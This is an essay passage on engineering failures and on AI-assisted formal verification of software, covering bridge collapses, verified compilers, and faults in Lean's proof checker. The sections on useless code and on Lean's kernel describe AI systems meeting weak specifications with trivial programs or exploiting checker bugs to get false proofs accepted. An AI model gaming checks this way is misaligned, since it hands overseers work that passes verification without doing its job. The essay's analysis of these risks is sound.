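Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading user of deflection theory, which accounts for how a suspension bridge's cables change shape under load. The theory showed that the weight of a long span helps keep it steady, so designers could use a shallower and cheaper deck. This was right for static loads. A board of three engineers, including Othmar Ammann and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, reported in 1941 that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces designers normally considered, including wind.

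The model left out how a moving deck changes the airflow around it. Once the deck began to twist, the altered airflow pushed it further in time with its own motion, so even a steady wind added energy to each cycle, an effect engineers call flutter. The timing does not fit the simple resonance that textbooks often describe, because the deck twisted about once every five seconds, whereas at that wind speed regular eddies would have formed behind it about once a second.

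The model was at fault, since a more accurate calculation with the same equations would still have shown the bridge to be safe. The collapse is also a good example of the Titanic effect. Older, heavier decks had resisted the wind partly through stiffness that their designers had added for other reasons, and deflection theory gave Moisseiff a reason to leave it out. Wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the 19th century, but the board found that engineers had not realised the same forces could affect such a large one.

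*Bridges and Software*, a blog post about lessons for programmers, contrasts Moisseiff with the Swiss engineer Robert Maillart. The mathematics of the time could not fully analyse Maillart's thin concrete arches, so he tested models by rolling barrels of concrete over them. Only one of his bridges has fallen, after an avalanche buried it. The post concludes that deflection theory was deeply flawed, but it seems fairer to say that engineers used it without checking for an effect it did not cover. Tests can also miss an effect if nobody includes the right load. Rolling barrels over a model of Moisseiff's bridge would not have revealed the flutter, but a wind tunnel could have. Engineers tested the replacement bridge in a wind tunnel, gave it a truss 10 m deep, and opened it in 1950.

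### Sleipner A: a mistake in the calculation

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. Its base was a group of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. On 23 August 1991, its builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for attaching the deck. A cell wall cracked at a depth of about 65 m, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up on the seabed. Nobody died, but the loss was about $700 million.

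The designers had used the finite element method, but where the round concrete cells met, the mesh was too coarse and some of its elements were badly distorted. As a result, the analysis underestimated the shear stress in critical walls by 47%, so the true stress was nearly 1.9 times the calculated one. An error that large can use up almost all the margin that partial factors provide. The walls were too thin, and some of the reinforcing bars were too short to make up for it.

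Here the calculation and the detailing of the reinforcement were at fault, but the underlying theory was sound. After the accident, engineers repeated the analysis with a finer mesh and calculated that the design would fail at a depth of 62 m, within 5% of the depth where it actually failed. The owners needed a replacement quickly, so engineers designed most of it by hand, using 1970s methods, before the new computer results were ready.

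Fetzer's argument has little bearing on this accident, because the mistake was in the mathematics. A proof that the computed stresses were close to the exact solution of the equations would have exposed it. The work on formalising finite elements described earlier has not yet reached that stage.

### The Francis Scott Key Bridge: a danger nobody had reassessed

On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed within seconds and six road workers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) approved its final findings in November 2025.

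The NTSB traced the first blackout to a single loose signal wire. Someone had fitted a label too close to the end of the wire, which kept the wire from going fully into its connector. When the connection failed, a circuit breaker opened and the ship lost propulsion and steering. The crew restored power, but a second blackout followed because the pump they had been using to supply the generators with fuel did not restart automatically. The NTSB found that the pilots and crew responded promptly, but the ship was too close to the bridge to avoid it. It also found that nobody had told the road workers to leave, although the police had stopped traffic from driving onto the bridge.

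The Key Bridge opened in 1977 and in 1980 survived a collision with a container ship about a tenth of the size of the *Dali*. In 1991, AASHTO published a method for calculating the risk of collapse from ship collisions and recommended that owners apply it to existing bridges. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, had not done so. The NTSB calculated that the risk was almost 30 times AASHTO's limit for critical bridges, which is 1 in 10,000 per year. This made the risk roughly 1 in 350 per year. If that risk stayed constant, a bridge would have about a 13% chance of collapsing within 50 years.

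The NTSB listed the lack of measures to protect the bridge as a contributing cause and urged the owners of 68 other American bridges to assess their own risk. The ships passing beneath the bridge had become much larger, and its owner had not checked whether the old assumptions still held. The steelwork and original strength calculations were not the problem.

### How often bridges fail

Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono (2003) studied 503 failures of American bridges between 1989 and 2000. They counted serious damage and partial collapses as well as total ones, and gave each failure one main cause:

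| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Floods and scour (water washing away the ground under the foundations) | 266 | 53% |
| Collisions | 59 | 12% |
| Overloading | 44 | 9% |
| Deterioration | 43 | 9% |
| Construction | 13 | 3% |
| Design | 3 | 0.6% |
| Other, including fire, earthquakes and ice | 75 | 15% |

Design mistakes are probably more common than this suggests, because a bridge can stand for decades before one causes it to fail. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis opened in 1967 and collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people. Its designers had made some of the steel plates that joined its main members about half as thick as they should have been. Forty years of use had given people confidence in the bridge but had not shown that the design was right.

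Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many bridges were at risk as well as how many failed. Wesley Cook, Paul Barr and Marvin Halling (2015) used New York State records from 1987 to 2011 to estimate that about 1 bridge in 4,700 collapses each year. If the same rate applies nationally, about 128 American bridges collapse each year (plausible range 87 to 222), most of which are small and attract little attention.

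AASHTO's target for strength corresponds to a nominal failure probability of about 1 in 370,000 per year. The Eurocode's nominal probability for ordinary structures is 1 in 770,000. The estimated collapse rate is almost 80 times the AASHTO figure and about 160 times the Eurocode figure. The collapse rate and the nominal probabilities measure different things, so the gap does not mean that the codes have missed their targets.

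The nominal probability is the chance that ordinary loads exceed the strength of one part of a new bridge, assuming the bridge was designed and built correctly. It leaves out most of the causes in the table. AASHTO sets separate limits for ship collisions, 1 in 10,000 per year for critical bridges and 1 in 1,000 for others, which are far less strict than 1 in 370,000. Overloading is the cause closest to what the nominal probability covers. If it causes 9% of collapses, about 1 bridge in 54,000 collapses from overloading each year, still about seven times the nominal figure. However, many of these collapses involve lorries heavier than the bridge's posted limit.

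The bridges also differ. The 503 that failed were 52.5 years old on average, so engineers had designed nearly all of them under older rules, and many had corroded or carried heavier traffic than their designers expected. Failure also has a different meaning in a design code. A girder fails under the code when its load exceeds its strength, but the bridge may stay up because neighbouring girders take some of the load.

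Finally, the nominal probability depends heavily on assumptions about very rare events. The 3 in 100,000 calculated earlier for a reliability index of 4 assumes that the safety margin is normally distributed. If the margin instead follows a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped, with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability is about 7 in 10,000, or 22 times as high. Engineers rarely have enough data to tell which curve describes the extremes better, so the nominal probability is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many bridges will fall.

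### What a tested model can justify

Barwise accepts that a proof is about a model, but he does not think this makes it worthless. He points out that all applied mathematics has the same gap between model and world. When people have good evidence that a model fits, a theorem about it gives them good reason to believe something about the world, though not certainty. He thinks models of computers are more reliable than most, because people understand quite well how a program makes a computer act. He uses the name "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of confusing a model with the thing it describes, and finds it among both supporters and critics of verification.

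The three failures mostly support him. The corrected analysis of Sleipner A predicted the depth of failure to within 5%, so a careful calculation beforehand would very probably have saved the platform. The Key Bridge's owner did not make a standard calculation that would have shown the bridge was in danger. Only the Tacoma Narrows Bridge failed because of something that engineers' usual calculations left out.

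A calculation can still make people too confident. Suppose a calculation gives a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of its assumptions is false and the structure will fail as a result. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000, and a more precise calculation would hardly change it, so the engineer would do better to test the assumption. Without a calculation, though, the engineer would not know which assumptions to test.

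McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, applies this to a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport. One specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs. It might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification requires the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots and the absence of aircraft outside the system. People can prove that the program's instructions will lead to safe landings if certain assumptions about these things are true, and then look for evidence that the assumptions are true. Bridge designers similarly calculate a beam's strength and rely on tests of the steel.

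Assumptions about people or unfamiliar surroundings are harder to support with evidence. Barwise remarks that modelling a computer, or even the solar system, is easy compared with modelling the people who will use a program. The Thule designers could in principle have proved that their software responded correctly to every radar signal in their specification. But to show that it would warn only of real attacks, they would also have needed to know what else in the sky could reflect radar.

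## Whether cheaper proofs close the gap

If people leave software unproved mainly because proofs are expensive, far more of it should come with proofs once they are cheap. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann made this forecast in *Prediction* (2025), an essay on AI and formal verification. He blamed the lack of proofs on their high cost, and guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's.

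Kleppmann expected AI to remove this obstacle within a few years. Language models sometimes produce nonsense, but that does little harm here, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Programmers would state the properties they wanted and let AI write both the code and its proof. They would look at the code no more often than they now look at the machine instructions a compiler produces.

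AI systems have since become very good at proving theorems. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's checker accepted the proof, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Most proofs about software take much less ingenuity.

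### From fuzz tests to proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to decompress files or read images. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification no longer needs the years of expert work that made it impractical for most projects.

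A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records any that make it crash. Someone first has to write a fuzz test, a short program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to part of the library. The fuzz test already implies a simple specification, that no string of bytes should cause a crash. Claude made this precise for the compiled program, which must exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports such proofs for 239 fuzz tests.

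"The program does not crash" is the closest thing in software to a standard limit state such as "the bridge does not collapse". It applies to almost any program, whatever its purpose, which made it possible to produce specifications for 123 libraries without asking their developers what the code should do.

The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. They rely on a model of what each instruction does to the processor and memory, and of how the Linux operating system responds to a program's requests. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, which checked every step. Because the proofs cover the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. Any memory error it introduced would be in the machine code, and the proof would fail.

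OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The total is 900 times the length of seL4's original proof, but the comparison is rough because AI-written proofs may be much longer than necessary.

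While trying to prove the programs safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. It repaired them and proved the corrected versions. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several examples:

- In one library, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its allotted memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, and only after using more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because they run faster.
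- Libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, had a security flaw.
- A logic error made it possible to get around a restriction on loading files.

The guarantees cover only programs that run as a single thread, or one sequence of instructions. Many large programs run several threads, whose steps can interleave in a vast number of ways. The guarantees also depend on the model of Linux being correct. The proofs apply to RISC-V processors, but most phones and personal computers use Arm or x86, so the versions of these libraries that run on them would need their own proofs. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of existing proofs to make the work considerably cheaper.

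A program can also produce the wrong answer without crashing. A decompressor that returned the wrong data would still satisfy the specification. Claude proved a stronger property for one part of the Linux kernel, the code that handles the zlib compression format. It showed that this code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format.

### Translating a textbook and verifying Signal

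Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an earlier project that measured how much human work AI can save. The task was to translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq into Lean, and to prove each translation equivalent to the original. A tool used the original text to generate the theorem stating this equivalence. An AI agent wrote the Lean version, another program converted it back into Rocq, and the agent then proved the theorem in Rocq.

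The AI agents completed 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. Six very hard statements among the other 39 held up the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the remaining 33. Theorem estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 person-years to do the whole job, roughly 350 times as long as they spent. The same reduction would cut the 20 person-years of work on seL4's proof to about three person-weeks.

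That comparison is probably too generous. The 2.75 person-years is an estimate, and the 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, not the work of building the tool. Textbook exercises are also tidier than an operating system. The agents never succeeded when they attempted a statement along with more than nine others it depended on. They did well because Theorem let them treat earlier translations as finished parts, similar to the modules Parnas recommended dividing programs into.

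Google DeepMind has since verified part of the widely used messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the code behind the app. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still cannot read its earlier messages. The proofs cover machine code for Arm processors and contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean. About 1.2 million of those lines concern the protocol's design and 5.3 million connect that design to the machine code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

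The project took four weeks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) says that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that Google has not disclosed the cost and that Signal's own earlier verification work sped up the analysis. A similar project starting from nothing may therefore take longer than four weeks.

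Benchmarks from 2025 show how quickly this ability developed. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes two of them. In Verina, a model must write a program, its specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. In the original tests, the best model wrote correct code for 61% of the problems but a successful proof for under 4%, with one attempt at each. In CLEVER, which contains 161 problems, a model must write a specification equivalent to a hidden one, and then a program that provably meets it. Theorem compared lf-lean with three earlier benchmarks, including Verina, and concluded that verified programming is catching up with ordinary AI programming. A trend across four benchmarks with different tasks is weak evidence, but the later proofs about real libraries support the same conclusion.

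### How useless code can meet a specification

Smith's factoring program, described earlier, met its specification without doing what its author wanted. Such programs can be hard to rule out, as the task of sorting a list of numbers shows. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is trivial because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order.

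Adding obvious requirements does not immediately solve the problem:

| The output must be | A useless program that qualifies | Its output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| in order | return an empty list | (empty) |
| in order and as long as the input | return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| in order, as long as the input, and made up of values from the input | repeat the first element | 3, 3, 3 |

The specification must also require every value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. For a list of numbers, only the correct output then meets the specification. If the program sorts the list in place, overwriting the original, the specification has to compare the final list with the list as it was at the start. If the author mistakenly compares the final list with itself, a program that erases the list will again meet the specification.

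Even the correct specification does not require the program to be fast. A program could meet it by trying every ordering of a list until it found the sorted one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

Few programmers would write any of these programs by accident. The danger is greater when an AI system keeps trying until the checker accepts a program, because one that returns an empty list is much easier to prove correct than one that really sorts. If nobody reads the code, as Kleppmann suggests, the specification is the main protection against such programs.

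Theorem had to avoid the same problem in its translations. Under a simple definition of equivalence, any two true statements are equivalent, so an agent could have translated "my C++ compiler is correct" as "True" and proved the translation valid. Theorem therefore also required the parts of a statement to correspond to the parts of its translation. CLEVER likewise excluded specifications that a trivial program could satisfy.

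### Deciding what to prove

Most of the recent successes started with a specification that already existed in some form. It came from fuzz tests for the 123 libraries, from the original textbook for lf-lean, and from a published standard for zlib. These are good sources, but each has a weakness. For instance, a translation that is provably equivalent to the original program reproduces the original's mistakes.

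An experiment with Claude gives some idea of how much it helps to know what to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule. When the model reasoned informally about whether the code was correct, it found all 21 bugs if the researchers told it the rule, but only eight if it had to work out the rule from the code. An AI agent that reviewed the code found 20 bugs with the rule and 11 without it.

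The difference overstates the difficulty of writing specifications, because a model that is given the rule the code breaks also learns where to look. Models are also getting better at working out the rules themselves. A newer one found 15 of the bugs by reviewing the code without the rules. It may have remembered some of those bugs from its training, but it also found five of the nine that no model could recall. This suggests that AI will help people write specifications for existing software. AI looks less promising for a new program, where there is no code to learn from and the customer may not yet know what the program should do.

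People also have to read the specifications. Kleppmann thinks that writing one is much easier than writing a proof by hand, and that AI could translate between formal and ordinary language with manageable risk. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 unproved lines, which make up the specifications and the model of the Arm processor. That is 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but three times the length of the original seL4 kernel's C code. Later projects can reuse the processor model but will need new specifications.

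ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification in the Signal project. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved each faulty version insecure. This is a useful test of a specification because a weak one might have allowed the bugs. But it shows only that the specification rules out those two mistakes and others like them.

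Errors can also arise when a project has several descriptions of the same system. FlashProve is a prototype from Anthropic and several partners that proves which language model produced a particular reply. It exists as a paper, as definitions and theorems in Lean, and as working code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers do not promise that all three agree, so someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

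Writing a specification can be worthwhile even before there is code to verify. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on Monad, a blockchain that must ensure accounts can pay their transaction fees. The company's engineers began formal verification with only a written design. Within a few weeks, while trying to prove in Rocq that the fees would always be covered, they found that the design checked the balances of too few accounts. Their first proof was about a model of the balance checks, and they later proved that the C++ function behaved the same way.

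### Keeping proofs working

The changes to seL4 described earlier showed that a small change to a program can require a large change to its proof. A proof can also stop working when the program has not changed. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Quentin Ochem of the software company AdaCore describes memory operations that he had proved correct in SPARK seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover could no longer prove this. Automatic provers use rules of thumb to search for a proof, and when developers improve those rules, some proofs become easier to find and others harder.

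Ochem knew that to repair the proof he had to find the checks that failed, give the prover more time, and add intermediate steps where it was still stuck. He expected this to take several days and had put it off for years because he could not justify spending the time on code he already knew was correct. In 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent. He found this particularly effective because the code already contained its specification and much of the reasoning behind the proof.

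This is only one programmer's experience, but AI can probably solve maintenance more completely than any other part of the problem. When the specification stays the same, a proof checker can check whether a repair has worked, and nobody needs to read the new proof. Claude's corrections to the open-source libraries are further evidence, since Claude also produced new proofs for the changed code. When a new feature changes what the program is supposed to do, someone has to revise the specification as well.

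### Objections to Kleppmann's forecast

In reply to *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (evakhoury, 2025), a Hacker News post linking to Kleppmann's essay, a reader called QuadrupleA argued that proof would not help with most everyday programming problems, such as confusing interfaces, customers who are unsure what they want, and changes to other companies' services that a program depends on. Much of this is true, but it does not rule out Kleppmann's forecast. Engineers do structural calculations for every bridge, even though the calculations do not make it convenient or attractive. The objection does suggest that cheaper proofs will benefit a file decompressor more than a shopping website.

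The comparison with mathematics can also mislead. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that the rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries, whereas someone must first define how each application should behave. Even then, users and attackers may do things its designers did not expect. But Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor quoted in the article, thinks the methods behind recent mathematical proofs will work for software too. He runs a company that is building such tools.

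AI has made the alternatives to proof cheaper as well. The same models that write proofs can review code, and in the experiment with 21 known bugs they also found 316 others in old versions of the same programs. If AI cuts the cost of the reviews, tests and repairs that Hoare credited with making software reliable, companies may simply do more of them. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proof has an advantage in security because it can rule out a whole class of flaws, so defenders don't have to find each one before attackers do. This argument is strongest for code that handles data from strangers, such as the libraries in OSS-Fuzz.

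Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early project, found that Claude could complete many difficult proof steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the work. Later projects needed less guidance on the proofs, though specialists still set them up. A software team without such specialists would need tools that fit into its usual work, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists these among the investments still needed. It also recommends verifying small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified version, since a proof doesn't protect users who keep running the old code.

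There are some signs that practice is slowly changing. The consultancy Thoughtworks publishes a regular guide that sorts new software techniques into categories such as "Adopt", "Trial" and "Assess". Thoughtworks' *Formal verification* notes that the 35th edition put TLA+, the design language that Amazon's engineers use, under "Assess", meaning that it is worth exploring. The consultancy thinks AI agents have made TLA+ cheaper to use and more valuable, but teams still have to check the specifications themselves. Kleppmann expected culture to become the main obstacle once the technology was ready.

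### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be the share of new critical code that ships with machine-checked proofs over the next few years. Researchers would need to define "critical" in advance, for example as the software in medical devices, aircraft, payment systems and operating system kernels. They should count proofs that a program cannot crash separately from proofs that it works as intended, and leave out proofs that developers abandon at the next release. They would also need to record the money and time spent on the proofs, including the time spent on specifications.

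If cost was the main obstacle, cheaper proofs should spread quickly through most of these industries, both proofs that a program won't crash and proofs that it does its job. If software is hard to verify because so much of it is new and has no agreed specification, proofs that a program won't crash should spread widely, but proofs that it does its job should remain concentrated in areas such as compression and encryption. If custom and law matter most, industries with similar costs should differ in how much they use proofs, depending on their training and rules.

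The 123 libraries could provide early evidence of whether cheaper proofs close the gap. Their maintainers did not have to write the specifications or the first proofs, which traditionally account for most of the expense. If AI can also update the proofs cheaply and most maintainers still let them go out of date, cost will no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

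## What faults remain in software that has been proved correct

Inexpensive proofs do little good if proved software fails as often as other software. Some evidence comes from researchers who searched verified programs and found quite a few faults, but in code, tools and assumptions that the proofs did not cover.

### Three searches for faults

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation whose result the C standard leaves undefined, such as signed overflow, because correct compilers can handle them differently.

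Over three years, researchers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, including CompCert, the verified compiler. But at least 124 of the GCC and LLVM bugs were in the middle end, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster. CompCert's middle end is proved correct, and Csmith found no bugs there. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time.

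Testing and repair also helped the unproved compilers. One release of LLVM produced wrong code for 7.5% of the random programs. Four releases later, after its developers had fixed many of the reported bugs, the rate was about 2 in a million. Csmith did not generate programs with strings or floating-point numbers, so the good result for CompCert does not cover those features.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent when messages go missing or arrive twice. The researchers read the code and tested it with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and other disturbances. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, the rules by which the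 servers coordinate. They also reviewed a year of bug reports on four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system.

The third program, lean-zip, is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the library by a Claude agent in April 2026. The agent received the code without its proofs and documentation, so that evidence of verification would not lead it to stop testing early. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs. It found two bugs, neither in the proved code, and no memory errors in the library's own code.

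The lack of memory errors is weaker evidence for the proof than it seems. Lean prevents most such errors in any program written in it, with or without a proof. The theorem also covers only data that the library compressed itself, while fuzzers mostly supply damaged files.

### Code outside the proof

Six of the wrong-code bugs in CompCert were in its front end, which translated C into a simpler form and had not been proved correct at the time. One of them made the compiler treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover C's rules for converting between numeric types.

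In the distributed systems, 11 of the 16 bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost data. Chapar accepted duplicate packets, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three, and the researchers found no shim bugs in it.

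One of the two lean-zip bugs was in the code that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. It read the size of the contents from the file's header and tried to allocate that much memory. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program.

Customers may not know which parts of a product have been proved correct. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in the company's cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both statements can be true, but a customer who runs the whole library is exposed to the vulnerabilities either way.

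### Wrong assumptions about the machine

CompCert's proof relies on a model of each processor the compiler supports. The PowerPC model omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field, so the compiler could put too large a number there. This did no harm because the assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had expected.

Verdi had a more serious problem of this kind. When a server that has been offline returns, another server makes a list of the updates the returning server missed. The function that makes the list came directly from proved code, and it calls itself once for each entry. When the list had more than 500,000 entries, the function ran out of stack memory, which holds the details of unfinished calls, and the server crashed. The returning server could then crash the others. Verdi's proof left out the limit on memory, much as Bentley's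 proof of binary search left out the limit on the size of integers.

The other bug from the lean-zip test was an integer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then received only 23 bytes but could write far more. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 released up to then, so it could also affect other verified programs.

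### Faults in specifications and tools

Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a bank's server that acts on both copies might make a payment twice. IronFleet's code ignored such duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they knew of the omission and did not count it as a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include ignoring duplicates. Google's researchers later tested their Signal specifications in a similar way.

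IronFleet's tools had a worse fault. One of them ran Dafny on each file and checked its output. If the solver crashed, Dafny first reported no errors and then reported the crash. The tool stopped at the first message and marked the file as verified. The solver did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. As a result, the tools could approve any program, even one that contained a false assertion.

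Fonseca and colleagues explain why proved components still do so well. One mistake by the programmer is enough to make an ordinary program fail, but a proved component fails to meet its specification only if a fault in the verification also hides the mistake. IronFleet's specification was incomplete, for instance, but its code was right.

### Faults in proof checkers

The kernel of Lean, the part that checks every step of a proof, had several faults in the summer of 2026. Such a fault is serious because anyone who can prove one contradiction can prove anything. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a repair on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin, with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to make the kernel accept false theorems.

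Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

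Lean's kernel translates some complicated definitions into simpler ones before checking them. The translation could drop parts of a definition, so the kernel never checked those parts, even if they contained a malformed expression. Lean normally catches such expressions before they reach the kernel. To exploit the bug, someone had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel, which an honest user is unlikely to do by accident. As with weak specifications, an AI system is more likely to find such a route.

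Using several independent checkers reduces this risk. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) notes that nanoda, a checker written separately in another language, did not have the kernel's bug. Kumar's disproof still passed a week-old version of nanoda because it also exploited an unrelated bug there, which nanoda's developers had just fixed. Brossard concluded in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) that a second checker had not been enough in this case. Lean's developers replied, in effect, that a second checker still helps because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date.

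The developers are right about accidental errors. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, a better result than Knight and Leveson had with their students' programs. But nobody can multiply the failure rates of two checkers when someone is looking for a proof that both will wrongly accept. The checkers must also be independent. Lean4Lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation", because it derives from the official kernel.

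The Lean Kernel Arena compares proof checkers on a shared set of tests. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, and 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject. Fifteen entries, including the official kernel, rejected all 97. The tests help protect against known mistakes, but they cannot reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

Once the developers have repaired a checker, rechecking old proofs takes little computing time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Brossard advises anyone who uses Lean for critical security work to recheck their proofs after a repair, and points out that a safety certificate based on Lean proofs would be in doubt until they are rechecked.

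More faults in Lean are likely. Brossard quotes its creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying, "This is going to keep happening." In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a fault outside the kernel, in how Lean cut up text. The same month, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announced a bet that, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of an important result would fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours.

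### The trusted base, layer by layer

A typical verified program depends on all the layers below. All the examples except the Pentium's division error come from the cases above. CakeML is a programming language with a compiler verified down to machine code, and Candle is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light.

| Layer | Known fault | What people have verified |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | IronFleet's did not rule out repeated requests | Some of its consequences, but not that it matches what people want |
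| Proof checker | Lean's kernel accepted a contradiction | Candle; the work on Lean4Lean is unfinished |
| Tools around the checker | IronFleet's ignored a crash | Very little |
| Compiler | CompCert's front end misread comparisons | Most of CompCert; CakeML |
| Runtime and libraries | Lean's requested too little memory | CakeML's memory management |
| Connections to network and disk | Verdi erased its old snapshot too early | Parts of IronFleet's |
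| Operating system | Not examined in these studies | The seL4 kernel, but not Linux or Windows |
| Model of the processor | CompCert's omitted a 16-bit limit | Mostly tested against real chips |
| Processor | The Pentium divided wrongly | Arithmetic circuits; a few small research processors |

Most projects verify only one or two of these layers. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Eric Wieser warned a programmer who planned to write mission-critical software in Lean that Lean's compiler is not verified. Projects can avoid trusting a compiler by proving the machine code itself correct, as Anthropic and Google did. In 2019, CakeML's developers went further and proved programs correct down to the circuit description of a simple processor.

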